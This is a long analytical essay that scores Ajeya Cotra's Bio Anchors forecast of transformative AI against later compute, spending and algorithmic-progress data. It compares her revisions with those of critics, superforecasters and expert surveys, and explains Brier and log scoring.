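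Third, she added an explicit anchor for a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain. The old short-horizon anchor assumed that feedback takes between one and 1,000 subjective seconds, with an average of about 32, while a language model gets feedback after about one. Dividing that anchor's median of 1e31 FLOP by 32 gives about 3e29. If methods improved threefold a year, Grok 4's effective compute in 2025 was within a factor of three of that, so this part of her revision can be tested soonest. A run on the historical trend would have passed 3e29 by the end of 2025. TAI hadn't arrived by October 2026, which counts somewhat against the new anchor, although the effects could lag behind training.

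The fourth reason was that spending and research affect each other. Profitable products attract investment, which pays for more research, and AI may do some of that research. Bio Anchors had used simple trend lines that Cotra said she hadn't thought about very much. She credited Carl Shulman, a researcher who advised on several of these points, with raising the issue, and Davidson with working it out. Davidson's takeoff model appeared five months later.

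Only the next two reasons were based mainly on new evidence. Bio Anchors had assumed an 80% chance that scaling up the methods of 2020 would eventually work. Deep learning hadn't stalled in the two years since, so she became modestly more confident that it would. Progress on some benchmarks had also been faster than forecasters predicted, though she was unsure how much to make of it. A commenter pointed out that most of the surprise came from two tests, MATH and MMLU, where developers had combined fairly simple techniques with huge amounts of computation. Finally, she corrected her figure for the price of computation in 2020.

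Most of the ten-year shift therefore came from arguments that someone could have made in 2020. The list also includes no new data on algorithmic progress, the input that later measurements found furthest off. Cotra did expect investment to speed up research. A commenter asked whether she still assumed that the compute needed for a given result halved every 2.5 years, when more recent data suggested every year.

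Some of her updates were toward longer timelines. Larger models turned out to need more data than she had assumed. She was also surprised that companies weren't selling more products built on language models, such as assistants that write emails or do simple shopping, or coding tools that people liked better than Codex, OpenAI's programming model at the time. OpenAI released ChatGPT three months later, so the shortage of products soon stopped being evidence for longer timelines.

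### Pressures on an update

Cotra acknowledged that her incentives pushed her to update too slowly. A big revision would make people doubt her earlier judgement, while a small one left open the chance that she had been right all along.

Other pressures favoured shorter timelines. Most of her friends already felt that TAI was close, and she thought this helped many of them justify careers devoted to AI risk. Shorter timelines also made her own choices since 2020 look better. For two years, critics had constantly told her that her timelines were too long and almost never that they were too short, although most economists and machine learning researchers would probably have said they were too short. She admitted that she had been less curious about their objections than she should have been, and that she had spent far more time imagining fast scenarios than slow ones.

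Outsiders can't tell which pressure had more effect. Cotra thought her revision might have brought her near the median of the people she spent most time with, but she wasn't sure and might still have expected TAI later than they did. If their views did influence hers, the group's agreement is weaker evidence than its size suggests.

### Cheap training and small companies

Cotra still rejected some claims that were often associated with short timelines. She didn't expect that discovering some "deep core of intelligence" would cause a sudden jump in generality. She gave only about a 15% chance that training TAI would cost under $10 billion, and a similar chance that the company training it would be worth less than 2% as much as the largest technology company. She thought a small laboratory was much more likely to grow into a huge company before building TAI than to build it while still small.

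Neither claim can be settled until somebody trains a transformative model, but the case for the first has become stronger. At the price per FLOP implied for Grok 4, adjusted for a year of cheaper hardware, $10 billion in 2026 would buy about 1.35e28 FLOP. If methods have improved threefold a year since 2020, that amounts to about 1e31 FLOP of effective compute, the median of the short-horizon anchor. Each year the same money would buy about four times as much effective compute as the year before, so it would reach the medium-horizon median in about 2032.

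However, developers with more money will probably spend it. If the cost of the largest run keeps growing 2.4-fold a year from Grok 4's $490 million, it will pass $10 billion around the end of 2028. A transformative model trained before then would probably cost less than $10 billion. Anyone who gives TAI more than a 15% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 should therefore think Cotra's 15% is too low.

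The second claim now looks less likely. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by July 2026. Even if the largest technology company were worth $5 trillion, the 2% threshold would be $100 billion, or about a year and a half of that revenue, and investors usually value fast-growing companies at many times their yearly sales. The leading AI developers have followed the path that Cotra considered likelier, so the claim would come true only if an outsider overtook them.

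The same growth affects the shape of her forecast. A reader asked why her yearly probability of TAI fell from nearly 4% in the late 2030s to 1% in the 2040s. Cotra replied that TAI was most likely to arrive during a spending boom. She expected developers to be spending tens of billions of dollars on training at some point in the 2040s or 2050s, after which budgets would be hard to raise quickly. OpenAI's budget for research and training probably passed $20 billion in 2026. On her reasoning, both the most likely years for TAI and the slowdown after them should come much sooner than she forecast.

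### Later dates for different events

After 2022 Cotra mostly forecast events other than TAI, so her dates don't form a single series. In November 2023 she, Daniel Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI) and Ege Erdil discussed on the forum LessWrong when AI would be able to automate 99% of the jobs that people did entirely remotely at the time. Her median was 13 years away, or about 2036, compared with four years for Kokotajlo and 40 for Erdil.

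In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours around the end of 2025, she said she expected AI to beat the best human experts at every task that can be done remotely, probably in the early 2030s. The 2023 forecast had a later date for an easier test.

She also gave an example there of how loosely people use the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence). At a conference in New York, a moderator defined it as AI that can do everything humans can and asked a panel of about ten whether it was more likely than not by 2030. Seven or eight panellists raised their hands, but she did not. Yet eight of the panellists then said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When she asked about this, they switched to a much weaker definition of AGI, under which it had more or less arrived.

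In January 2026, Cotra proposed a test with a standard that would be harder to lower, which was whether a population of AI systems could survive and keep growing without any people. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) thought this plausible within five to ten years, and in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* she called it more likely than not within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who has written about robots and self-driving cars, gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years because he expected practical obstacles in the physical world to slow it down.

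Cotra defined three stages in the automation of AI research in a 2026 post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. At "adequacy", AI could make at least some progress with no people involved. At "parity", removing the AI would slow research more than removing all the people. At "supremacy", research would go faster without people. She expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps two years after that, and supremacy within another year. She warned that when a milestone is only a few years away, the choice of definition can double or triple the median estimate of the time left.

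| Date of forecast | Event | Cotra's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | TAI | 15% by 2036, median about 2050 |
| August 2022 | TAI, with automated AI research as a sufficient route | 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, median about 2040 |
| November 2023 | AI able to automate 99% of fully remote jobs | median about 2036 |
| around the end of 2025 | AI better than the best experts at all remote work | probably early 2030s |
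| January 2026 | self-sufficient AI | plausible within 5 to 10 years |
| 2026 | parity in AI research | about 2030 |

The second and last rows are the most comparable. In 2022 Cotra counted AI that speeds up AI research manyfold as enough for TAI, and she expected parity to speed up AI research massively. If the two events are roughly the same, her date moved about ten years earlier over four years, and the expected wait fell from 18 years to about four. The earlier move, from 2050 to 2040, partly reflects the lower bar for TAI.

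### Forecasts that resolve within a year

Cotra also answered a survey in December 2024 about what would happen by the end of 2025, and in January 2026 she graded her answers on Planned Obsolescence. She had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark. The exception was the easier part of FrontierMath, where the best score jumped from about 2% to 24% a week after she answered, when OpenAI announced its o3 model.

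She had been far too cautious about revenue. She predicted that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would rise from $4.5 billion to $17 billion, and the survey's organisers put the result at $30.5 billion. She suspected that the organisers' starting figure was too low, and a friend had found about $6.4 billion. Applying her predicted growth to that figure gives $24 billion, which is much closer to the result.

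Her median forecast for December 2026 was $110 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI together had already reached about $105 billion by August, according to press reports. She also forecast that the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, would rise from 154 to 169. Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167 in September. At the growth rate she cited, 15.5 points a year, the record would reach about 171 by the end of December, so this forecast looks close to right.

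She revised her forecast for the METR time horizon in less than two months. In January, her median for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. In March, by then working at METR, she wrote on Planned Obsolescence (2026) that this was much too conservative, and guessed over 100 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had just scored about 12 hours, but the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so she relied more on the model's results on individual tasks. It had solved 14 of the suite's 19 tasks estimated to take people longer than eight hours at least some of the time.

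She also had a theoretical reason, which is relevant to the long horizons in Bio Anchors. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide among several people, but a month-long software project is fairly easy, and a project that takes years nearly always consists of smaller ones. AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might then manage projects of any size by having some copies assign work to others. Cotra doubted that this would work fully, because splitting a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs the wider picture might itself take two months. Still, in 2020 she had listed breaking up long tasks as one of several ways around her default assumption, and now she thought it might work for a surprisingly large class of software.

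Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research shortened his timelines at about the same time. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from 15% to just under 30%. He had watched AI complete months' worth of software work when it could easily test its own results, but he still found its judgement poor on less well-specified projects.

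Cotra kept her probability of near-full automation of AI research by the end of 2026 at 10%. In January she had defined near-full automation as the leading company being able to dismiss all its technical staff with its progress slowing by less than a quarter. For the same date, she gave a 5% chance to AI that beats the top expert in every field, 2.5% to self-sufficient AI and 0.5% to an unrecoverable loss of control.

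She had also chosen ten tasks for 2026, five that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by December and five with about a 20% chance. She scored them early, in August, with help from two AI models in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

| Field | About 80% likely | In August | About 20% likely | In August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Pokémon, as well as a typical ten-year-old | done | Slay the Spire 2, as well as a top player with similar practice | not done |
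| Logistics | a child's birthday party for about 20 | unclear | a wedding for 100 | far off |
| Video | a coherent four-minute story | close | a festival-standard film of over ten minutes | not done |
| Game design | a passable two-hour visual novel | probably done | a ten-hour game as good as one she admires | not done |
| Mathematics | the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | done | a paper fit for a top journal | arguable |

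The last entry is arguable because AI had settled more than a dozen open questions with machine-checked proofs, but several people doubted that it could explain the work well enough to write the paper. Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The count is less dramatic, since she expected AI to do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of December, and by mid-August it had done three of the easier ones and perhaps one of the harder ones. She added that she had picked tasks that are easy to specify, which tend to suit AI, and she didn't think the results should automatically raise her odds on the extreme outcomes.

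Her long-range dates, by contrast, have moved in only one direction. A forecaster who makes full use of the evidence shouldn't be able to predict which way her next revision will go. These few moves fit the reluctance she described in 2022, but they don't prove that she updated too slowly, since a single unexpected boom could explain them all.

### Davidson and Karnofsky

Davidson and Karnofsky have not published a comparable series of revised dates. Davidson's later work concerns how the feedback would run more than when it would start. In her 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra recommended his *Three types of intelligence explosion*, published by the research organisation Forethought. As she described it, AI that improves software would still depend on people for its chips. To expand without them, AI would have to take over the whole supply chain, from raw materials to the machines that build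 the chip factories' equipment. The takeoff model already included research on chips, so the later work extends Davidson's earlier framework. It does not settle whether he would still defend a date in the early 2040s. For Karnofsky, the best evidence is still his 2021 view that Bio Anchors was more likely to be too late than too early, which he held before most of the data existed.

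## How critics and other forecasters did

In 2022 a group of forecasters with strong track records expected TAI far later than Cotra did, while her best-known critics expected it sooner. Several of them also disagreed with her about particular inputs, and later data can test some of those disagreements.

### Superforecasters on the same inputs

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters (people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts on topics related to existential risk. They worked in teams and argued in writing, and they stopped updating their forecasts a month before ChatGPT came out.

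Three of the questions were close to inputs in Bio Anchors: the price of computing power, the cost of the largest AI experiment, and how much less computation new methods would need to match AlexNet at recognising images. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar converted the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's units. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each question, and too few AI specialists answered to analyse their forecasts separately.

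| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) | $490 million (Grok 4, 2025) |
| Years for that cost to double | 2.5 | 8.4 | 0.8 |
| FLOP per dollar | 4e17, corrected in 2022 to 3.8e18 (2025) | 7e17 (2024) | about 1e18 (Grok 4, 2025) |
| Years for FLOP per dollar to double | 2.5 | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| Years for better methods to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 | 1.6 | about 0.7 |

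The superforecasters were most wrong about spending on training. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in the year of the tournament, and even the lower estimate of its cost, $40 million, is more than they expected anyone to spend by the end of 2024. Their starting value and doubling time imply a median of about $300 million for 2050, and xAI spent more than that on Grok 4 in 2025.

The other forecasters had some excuse, since almost nothing about GPT-4 was public at the time. Many of them estimated current costs and applied a modest multiplier, whereas Cotra worked backwards from what a company would pay for a transformative model. They also seem to have overlooked unreleased models, which the question covered. Multiplying their figure by eight, the top of Cotra's range for how much larger secret training runs might be, gives $280 million, close to her conservative forecast.

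Whether Cotra or the superforecasters better predicted the price of computation depends on how it is measured. Hadshar concluded in 2023 that Cotra's corrected figure was bound to prove more accurate, because Epoch AI already put the best chips at about 4.2e18 FLOP per dollar. But a chip that costs $30,000 and does 1e15 FLOP per second has to run at full speed for four years to deliver that much per dollar. The superforecasters were closer than either of Cotra's figures to the amount of computation xAI apparently got per dollar. They were still too pessimistic about the trend, partly because their question left out gains specific to machine learning, such as those from less precise arithmetic.

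They forecast algorithmic progress more accurately than Cotra did, although their forecasts covered only image recognition. She had started from similar data but assumed a slower rate of progress.

Hadshar also ran Cotra's model with the superforecasters' medians but kept Cotra's training requirements. The median date for TAI moved from about 2050 to about 2090, and the chance of TAI by 2050 fell from 46% to 20%. The slower spending growth that the superforecasters predicted was their largest error, and it caused more of the delay than any other input. With the most aggressive values in their 90% ranges, the median was still about 2065.

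The superforecasters' overall view was even more sceptical. They gave a 3.75% chance that by 2070 the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year, which was the survey's definition of TAI. The model gives about 35% with their inputs. They also put the chance by 2100 at 3%, which is inconsistent because the later period includes the earlier one. These long-range answers probably don't reflect much careful thought.

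Writing in a personal capacity in 2023, Hadshar expected both Cotra and the superforecasters to be wrong about the cost of the largest training run by 2025, with the superforecasters much further off. She guessed $650 million, which is closer than either forecast to the estimated cost of Grok 4. She also expected the superforecasters to be more accurate than Cotra on algorithmic progress and less accurate on everything else. Apart from the disputed price figure, she has been right about that so far. She had been working with FRI since November 2022, so any bias would more likely have favoured the tournament.

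### Critics of the trend lines

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that Bio Anchors was an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, would continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper for long enough, developers can afford almost any amount that TAI might require. If the price of computation falls no further, Cotra's model still gives a 34% chance of TAI by 2100. If the price falls about 900-fold, the chance rises to 52%, and in her full forecast it is 78%.

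Those numbers show less dependence on Moore's law than the criticism suggests. The training requirements in Bio Anchors span more than 20 orders of magnitude, so each order of magnitude of computation adds roughly five or six percentage points to the forecast probability, whatever its source. Prices have also followed Cotra's trend so far. Her 2100 forecast relies on that trend much more than her 2036 forecast does, so most of the objection is still untested.

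Nostalgebraist was right that a model with many parts can depend on one or two numbers its author hardly researched, a broader problem with such forecasts. He gave algorithmic progress as an example. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* notes that he mentioned it almost as an aside, though it turned out to matter far more than Moore's law. Another early critique, *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, called the draft the most useful report on the subject so far, but doubted that its arguments should make anyone much less uncertain about when transformative AI will arrive.

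In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn (2022), later of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, changed several of Cotra's inputs and got a median of 2036 for when enough computation would be available to train TAI. He assumed that the compute requirement halves every 1.3 to 1.6 years and that a transformative model needs about a third of the brain's computation per second, where Cotra assumed ten times the brain's. He also gave the evolution and genome anchors much less weight.

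He was right that Cotra had assumed too slow a rate of algorithmic progress, but his own rate was also too slow. His rate implies about an 18-fold gain between 2020 and 2026, compared with fivefold at Cotra's rate and about 730-fold if methods improved threefold a year.

His assumption of a smaller model probably brought the date forward more than his assumption of faster algorithmic progress. In Cotra's formula, a model that does 30 times less computation also has about 30 times fewer parameters and needs less data. Together these cut the training requirement about 500-fold for the neural network anchors. Faster algorithmic progress cuts it only about another 25-fold by 2036. Nobody has trained a transformative model, so his assumption about its size is still a guess.

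Hobbhahn's other main criticism was that Bio Anchors was overconfident because it used single values for how fast computation gets cheaper and algorithms improve. Suppose Cotra had given a one-in-five chance that algorithms would improve threefold a year with no limit. If they did, effective compute would pass the medium-horizon median in about 2032, so the chance of TAI by 2036 would be at least 50%. Giving that case one-fifth of the weight and her original 15% the rest makes the overall chance at least 22%, or about one and a half times her original figure, though her median would have moved by only a few years.

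The draft also uses single values for the limits on algorithmic progress, and these look at least as doubtful as the rate. A reader quoted them in a reply to Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025). Cotra capped the gain from 2020 to 2100 at about 100-fold for the short-horizon anchor and 1,000-fold for the medium-horizon one. At threefold a year, methods passed the first limit in 2024 and come close to the second by the end of 2026.

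Correcting the rate of algorithmic progress but keeping the limit hardly changes the medium-horizon date. At Cotra's own rate for that anchor, a halving of the compute required every two years, progress already reaches the 1,000-fold limit in 2040. Developers then have to wait until they can afford 3e31 FLOP, around 2045 on her projections for spending and prices. With a faster rate, they would only reach the limit sooner and wait longer. Correcting algorithmic progress therefore requires changing the limit as well as the rate, but Cotra's critics mostly discussed the rate.

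In December 2023, Hobbhahn wrote that his median had moved to 2030 or earlier. He withdrew his one argument for later dates, a slowdown in hardware, because he had looked only at 32-bit arithmetic. He also now put substantial probability on AI that could automate most existing jobs before 2026, which did not happen. In the 2022 post, he had thought it possible, though not likely, that a model like GPT-5 would be transformative. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was not transformative.

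### Yudkowsky's objection to biological comparisons

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argued that the method could not work at all, even with corrected inputs. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because chips and neurons use energy too differently for the comparison to help. He argued that they use computation just as differently, and that people miss this only because they understand computation in brains less well. On his account, the arrival date depends on how much hardware is available, how much researchers know, and how much hardware they need at each level of knowledge, and forecasters can plot only the first of these.

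He also checked Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress against history, which anybody could have done in 2020. If the compute needed for a given result halves every two to three years, methods from before the transformer should have been able to match GPT-2 with about twice its training compute. Likewise, 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute should have been enough to produce a professional-level Go program with 2006 methods. He found both implausible. Later experiments support him on the first. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 29-fold advantage for transformers on their stricter test and extrapolated to a much larger one at greater scale.

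Yudkowsky's appeal to "Platt's law" was weaker. The writer Charles Platt observed that people always forecast strong AI about 30 years ahead, and Cotra's 2020 median of 2050 fits exactly. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky answered that the comparison with earlier forecasts did little to undermine the report. By 2022 Cotra expected to wait only 18 years, rather than the 30 that Platt's law predicts.

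In his dialogue, Yudkowsky raises a good objection to his own position. If biological estimates contain no information, he can't use them to show that Cotra's date is too late. He accepted this and made two separate claims, that her method reveals very little about the date and that his own understanding of AI led him to think her dates were too late.

Karnofsky defended Bio Anchors in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* as a way to set bounds on when TAI will arrive. He agreed with most of the specific weaknesses critics had raised. His defence makes the report harder to refute, because an early arrival of TAI wouldn't contradict an upper bound, but it also makes the report less useful to anyone deciding what to do in the next ten years.

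Yudkowsky suspected that the GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain and trained in the same way, would stop improving at about the level he imagined for GPT-4, which did not yet exist. The best models are now far beyond GPT-4, but his guess remains untested because developers got there partly with reinforcement learning, and no published model has anything like the 300 trillion parameters he was discussing.

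He gave "mixture-of-experts", in which a network runs only some of its parts on each piece of text, as an example of an advance that could invalidate Cotra's calculation. He didn't expect it to prove useful, and said he wouldn't have drawn attention to it if he had. Developers now use it widely, including in DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-20b, so he was wrong about the technique, but he was right that researchers would keep finding ways to train models with less compute.

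### Whether reasoning models are a new paradigm

Yudkowsky expected a change of approach too large to model as ordinary algorithmic progress. Scott Alexander argues in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that no such change has happened. He considers the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 an interesting bend in one trend, but too small to explain why the forecast was late.

Other readers replied that this was the sort of change Yudkowsky meant. Earlier generations of GPT each took about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, while GPT-5 probably took less than ten times as much as GPT-4. Much of the rest of the improvement came from reinforcement learning and from letting the model work longer on each answer. Bio Anchors has no term for computation spent while a model is in use. Cotra's defenders answer that long answers soon cost more than hiring a person, which limits how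 far developers can substitute them for training.

Yudkowsky's essay offers a more precise test than the vague word "paradigm". He counted improvements like mixture-of-experts as part of deep learning, but wrote that even one of these would overturn Cotra's calculation if it made costs fall by more than half every two years. Reasoning models meet that test, because Ho and Berg estimated that early ones brought a tenfold gain, which would take more than eight years at Cotra's rate of progress. At threefold a year, the same gain would take only about two years. Reasoning models therefore exceeded what Bio Anchors allowed for as Cotra wrote it, but a version with a realistic rate of progress could have accounted for them.

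Alexander gives Yudkowsky more credit for an argument that doesn't depend on any particular invention. If deep learning were going to produce TAI only in the 2050s, researchers would have had three decades to find a faster method. TAI should therefore come sooner than Bio Anchors suggests, either because deep learning works sooner or because something replaces it. The argument was a sound reason to expect an earlier date, but it gives no way to calculate one.

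Yudkowsky's own dates are hard to score because he has rarely stated any. In the 2021 essay, he recalls writing in 1999 that 2020 was the most realistic date for AI that improves itself far beyond human level. He also accepted a bet at even odds that AI would kill everyone by January 1, 2030, though *Biological Anchors* notes that he wasn't entirely serious. One commenter in the 2025 discussion took 2028 to 2030 as his implied median for AI able to kill everyone and run the economy by itself. The commenter guessed that Cotra's 2020 median for the same event would have been about 2056, and thought Yudkowsky's forecast would look better if such AI arrived before 2037. Yudkowsky replied that his real answer to Cotra had been that nobody knew.

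### What Open Philanthropy believed

In late 2025 Yudkowsky publicly asked whether he had been unfair to Open Philanthropy. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he wrote that before ChatGPT the organisation had worked from a median estimate of about 30 years until human-level AI and a less than 10% chance that AI would ruin humanity's future. He believed that these views controlled its funding and that it promoted them over better ones. He asked for evidence that people with shorter timelines and higher estimates of the risk had held real power over large grants, and said that evidence that the organisation tolerated dissent would not change his mind.

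A respondent with some inside knowledge agreed that those were roughly the organisation's beliefs around 2020, but thought they had made little difference to grants for technical research. People usually plan for early arrival even if they think it unlikely, because they can do more about it. The respondent had worked at a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded, and recalled asking an Open Philanthropy staff member for an opinion, which the staff member declined to give to avoid influencing grantees.

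Another respondent cited Karnofsky's 2016 post, in which he wrote that he would not have given the cause such high priority if he had not believed there was at least a 10% chance of TAI within 20 years. The respondent thought most of the organisation's AI safety spending was aimed at scenarios in which AI arrived earlier and the danger was greater than Yudkowsky described.

Yudkowsky wasn't persuaded, and compared the organisation to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship who tells the passengers it has a 10% chance of going down within a week. The expert may be more cautious than the other passengers but still keep them out of the lifeboats. Yudkowsky also suspected that researchers learn what their funders want to hear. He gave the example of superforecasters working for a grant-maker who gave AI a 1% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from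 OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

The 2016 post is the best evidence in this exchange, because Karnofsky wrote it before anyone could know how the forecasts would turn out. It shows that a median forecast decades away was compatible with spending money on earlier scenarios. Most of the other evidence is recollection, some of it second-hand. One commenter remembered a private event in 2018 at which people close to the organisation took short timelines seriously but asked for confidentiality, because they feared that publicity would attract more developers. If that is accurate, some insiders may have privately believed in shorter timelines than the published ones. None of the replies measured how Bio Anchors affected people outside the organisation, which was half of Yudkowsky's complaint.

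The timing of the takeoff model was also in dispute, because its release two months after ChatGPT might suggest that Open Philanthropy had waited until short timelines were respectable. Davidson had very probably reached his main conclusions before ChatGPT came out, though, since the organisation's large reports usually took more than a year to write and review.

### Expert opinion in 2026

Surveys and forecasting sites now give dates from 2028 to well past 2100, mostly for events other than TAI. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. That is a demanding test of ability, but unlike TAI, it doesn't require a jump in economic growth.

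The forecasting site Metaculus has questions about two easier milestones. A "weakly general" AI has to pass a short list of tests, including a school mathematics exam and an old video game. A "general" AI has to pass a long Turing test and assemble a model car, among other things. AI Futures Project forecasts when there will be a "superhuman coder", which needs to replace only an AI company's programmers.

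AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 machine learning researchers in 2023 about something harder than any of these. Some estimated when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others estimated when machines will be able to do so in every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the results.

| Forecaster | Event | Median |
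|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | superhuman coder | December 2031 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | first general AI system | October 2032 |
| FRI superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| FRI experts, spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | machines better at every task | 2047 |
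| AI Impacts, 2023 | machines better in every occupation | 2116 |

The two AI Impacts medians, for tasks and for occupations, are 69 years apart, although an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks, so the wording of the question evidently affects the answers a great deal. The task median had been 13 years later, around 2060, in the 2022 survey, so AI researchers as a group then expected advanced AI later than Cotra did.

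FRI's experts also put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%. Multiplying that by one half gives about a 40% chance by 2050, though combining two group medians this way is only approximate. Bio Anchors gives about a 46% chance of TAI by 2050 and 78% by 2100. If TAI arrives this century, the model's median date is about 2045. FRI's panel, surveyed in 2026 after seeing six more years of progress, therefore gave a slightly later date for AGI than the 2020 model gives for TAI.

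That is hard to reconcile with Alexander's description of current opinion. He says the debate is mostly over dates between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and attributes later dates to people who expect current methods to fail. He may be right about the researchers and writers who argue about timelines most often, but a median around 2050 is still common among experts who answer surveys.

There are good reasons to give the panel's date less weight than its credentials suggest. FRI wrote in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. In 2022 the superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, on a different definition, and the group FRI surveyed in 2026 had a median of 2047 if AGI arrives this century. Superforecasters have apparently moved further in four years than Cotra did between 2020 and 2022. But the Metaculus dates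 don't contradict the panel's, because a system could pass every test Metaculus uses and still do worse than a good lawyer or manager.

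## What can and cannot be scored by the end of 2026

Comparing medians shows how far apart forecasters are, but not who is right. To find that out, forecasters use scoring rules, which turn a stated probability and an outcome into a number. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, graded 25-year forecasts with two of them. The Brier score is

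(f − x)²

where f is the probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Somebody who gives an event 90% gets 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while somebody who always answers 50% gets 0.25 every time.

The logarithmic score is −ln(f) if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it doesn't. It penalises confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score, whereas the worst possible Brier score is 1. Under both rules, forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe.

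Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster who answers 10% on a hundred questions is well calibrated if about ten of the events occur. One event can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, because 10% is compatible with either outcome. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster may not be able to tell likely events from unlikely ones, since giving every question the average frequency also produces perfect calibration.

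Cotra chose ten tasks for 2026 and gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do each of five and about a 20% chance for each of the other five. If those probabilities are right and the tasks are independent, her average Brier score should be about 0.16, but with only ten questions, chance alone would typically move it by 0.08 in either direction. The score also doesn't show whether she overestimated or underestimated progress. She would get 0.16 if AI could do four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. She would get the same score if it could do all five easier tasks and two harder ones, although that result would suggest that she had underestimated progress.

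### Six years without transformative AI

Bio Anchors put the median date for TAI about 30 years ahead, so by the end of 2026 the only evidence on its headline forecast is that TAI has not arrived. Cotra's 2022 update implied a 10% chance of TAI by then. For comparison, suppose another forecast gave 3%. That figure is illustrative, but a curve that reaches 8% by 2030 would give about that.

The first forecast gave a probability of 0.97 to TAI not arriving, and the second gave 0.90. The absence of TAI therefore favours the first by a factor of 0.97/0.90, or about 1.08. Someone who had thought the two equally credible should now give the first a probability of about 52%. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take 40 independent questions with the same two probabilities, all ending in non-events. If TAI had arrived, that would have favoured the second forecast by a factor of 3.3.

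This comparison tests the early part of each curve and says little about the medians. If an event has the same chance f of happening every year, its chance of happening within T years is

1 − (1 − f)^T

A forecaster who assumed a constant yearly chance of TAI from 2020 and a median of 2050 would put that chance at about 2.3%, which gives 13% by the end of 2026. That is more than the 10% in Cotra's 2022 forecast, even though her median was ten years earlier. If TAI has not arrived by then, its absence would slightly favour Cotra's forecast.

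Waiting another ten years may not help much in judging between Cotra's two forecasts. She gave TAI a 15% chance of arriving by 2036 in the first and 35% in the second. If it has not arrived by the end of 2036, that will favour the first by a factor of only 1.3. Arrival between 2031 and 2036 would favour the second by a factor of about three.

The absence of TAI in 2026 hardly separates the two forecasts, because both put its arrival later. The measured inputs favour the shorter forecast, because effective compute grew much faster than Bio Anchors assumed. That is a good reason to move towards the earlier date, but it doesn't settle the date, because nobody knows the training requirement for TAI.

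If the two pieces of evidence are independent, their factors multiply. If fast growth in inputs was, say, three times as likely under the view behind the shorter forecast, the combined evidence favours that forecast by a factor of 3/1.08, or about 2.8. Nobody can calculate the real factor for Bio Anchors, because Cotra gave single values for these growth rates and no probabilities for faster or slower ones.

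### Evidence from other long forecasts

Open Philanthropy had looked into this problem the year before Cotra finished her draft. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) searched for the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague to judge, few included probabilities, and there was usually no simple forecasting method to compare them with.

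Tetlock and colleagues later provided better evidence. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters estimated which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated which borders would change. Specialists in nuclear proliferation did better than non-specialists, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. Specialists in border disputes did no better than non-specialists (0.097 against 0.092), and errors grew 2.5 times as fast with forecast length for borders as for nuclear powers.

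This is modest support for a 30-year forecast about AI. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly, whereas the cost of the largest AI training run more than doubles every year.

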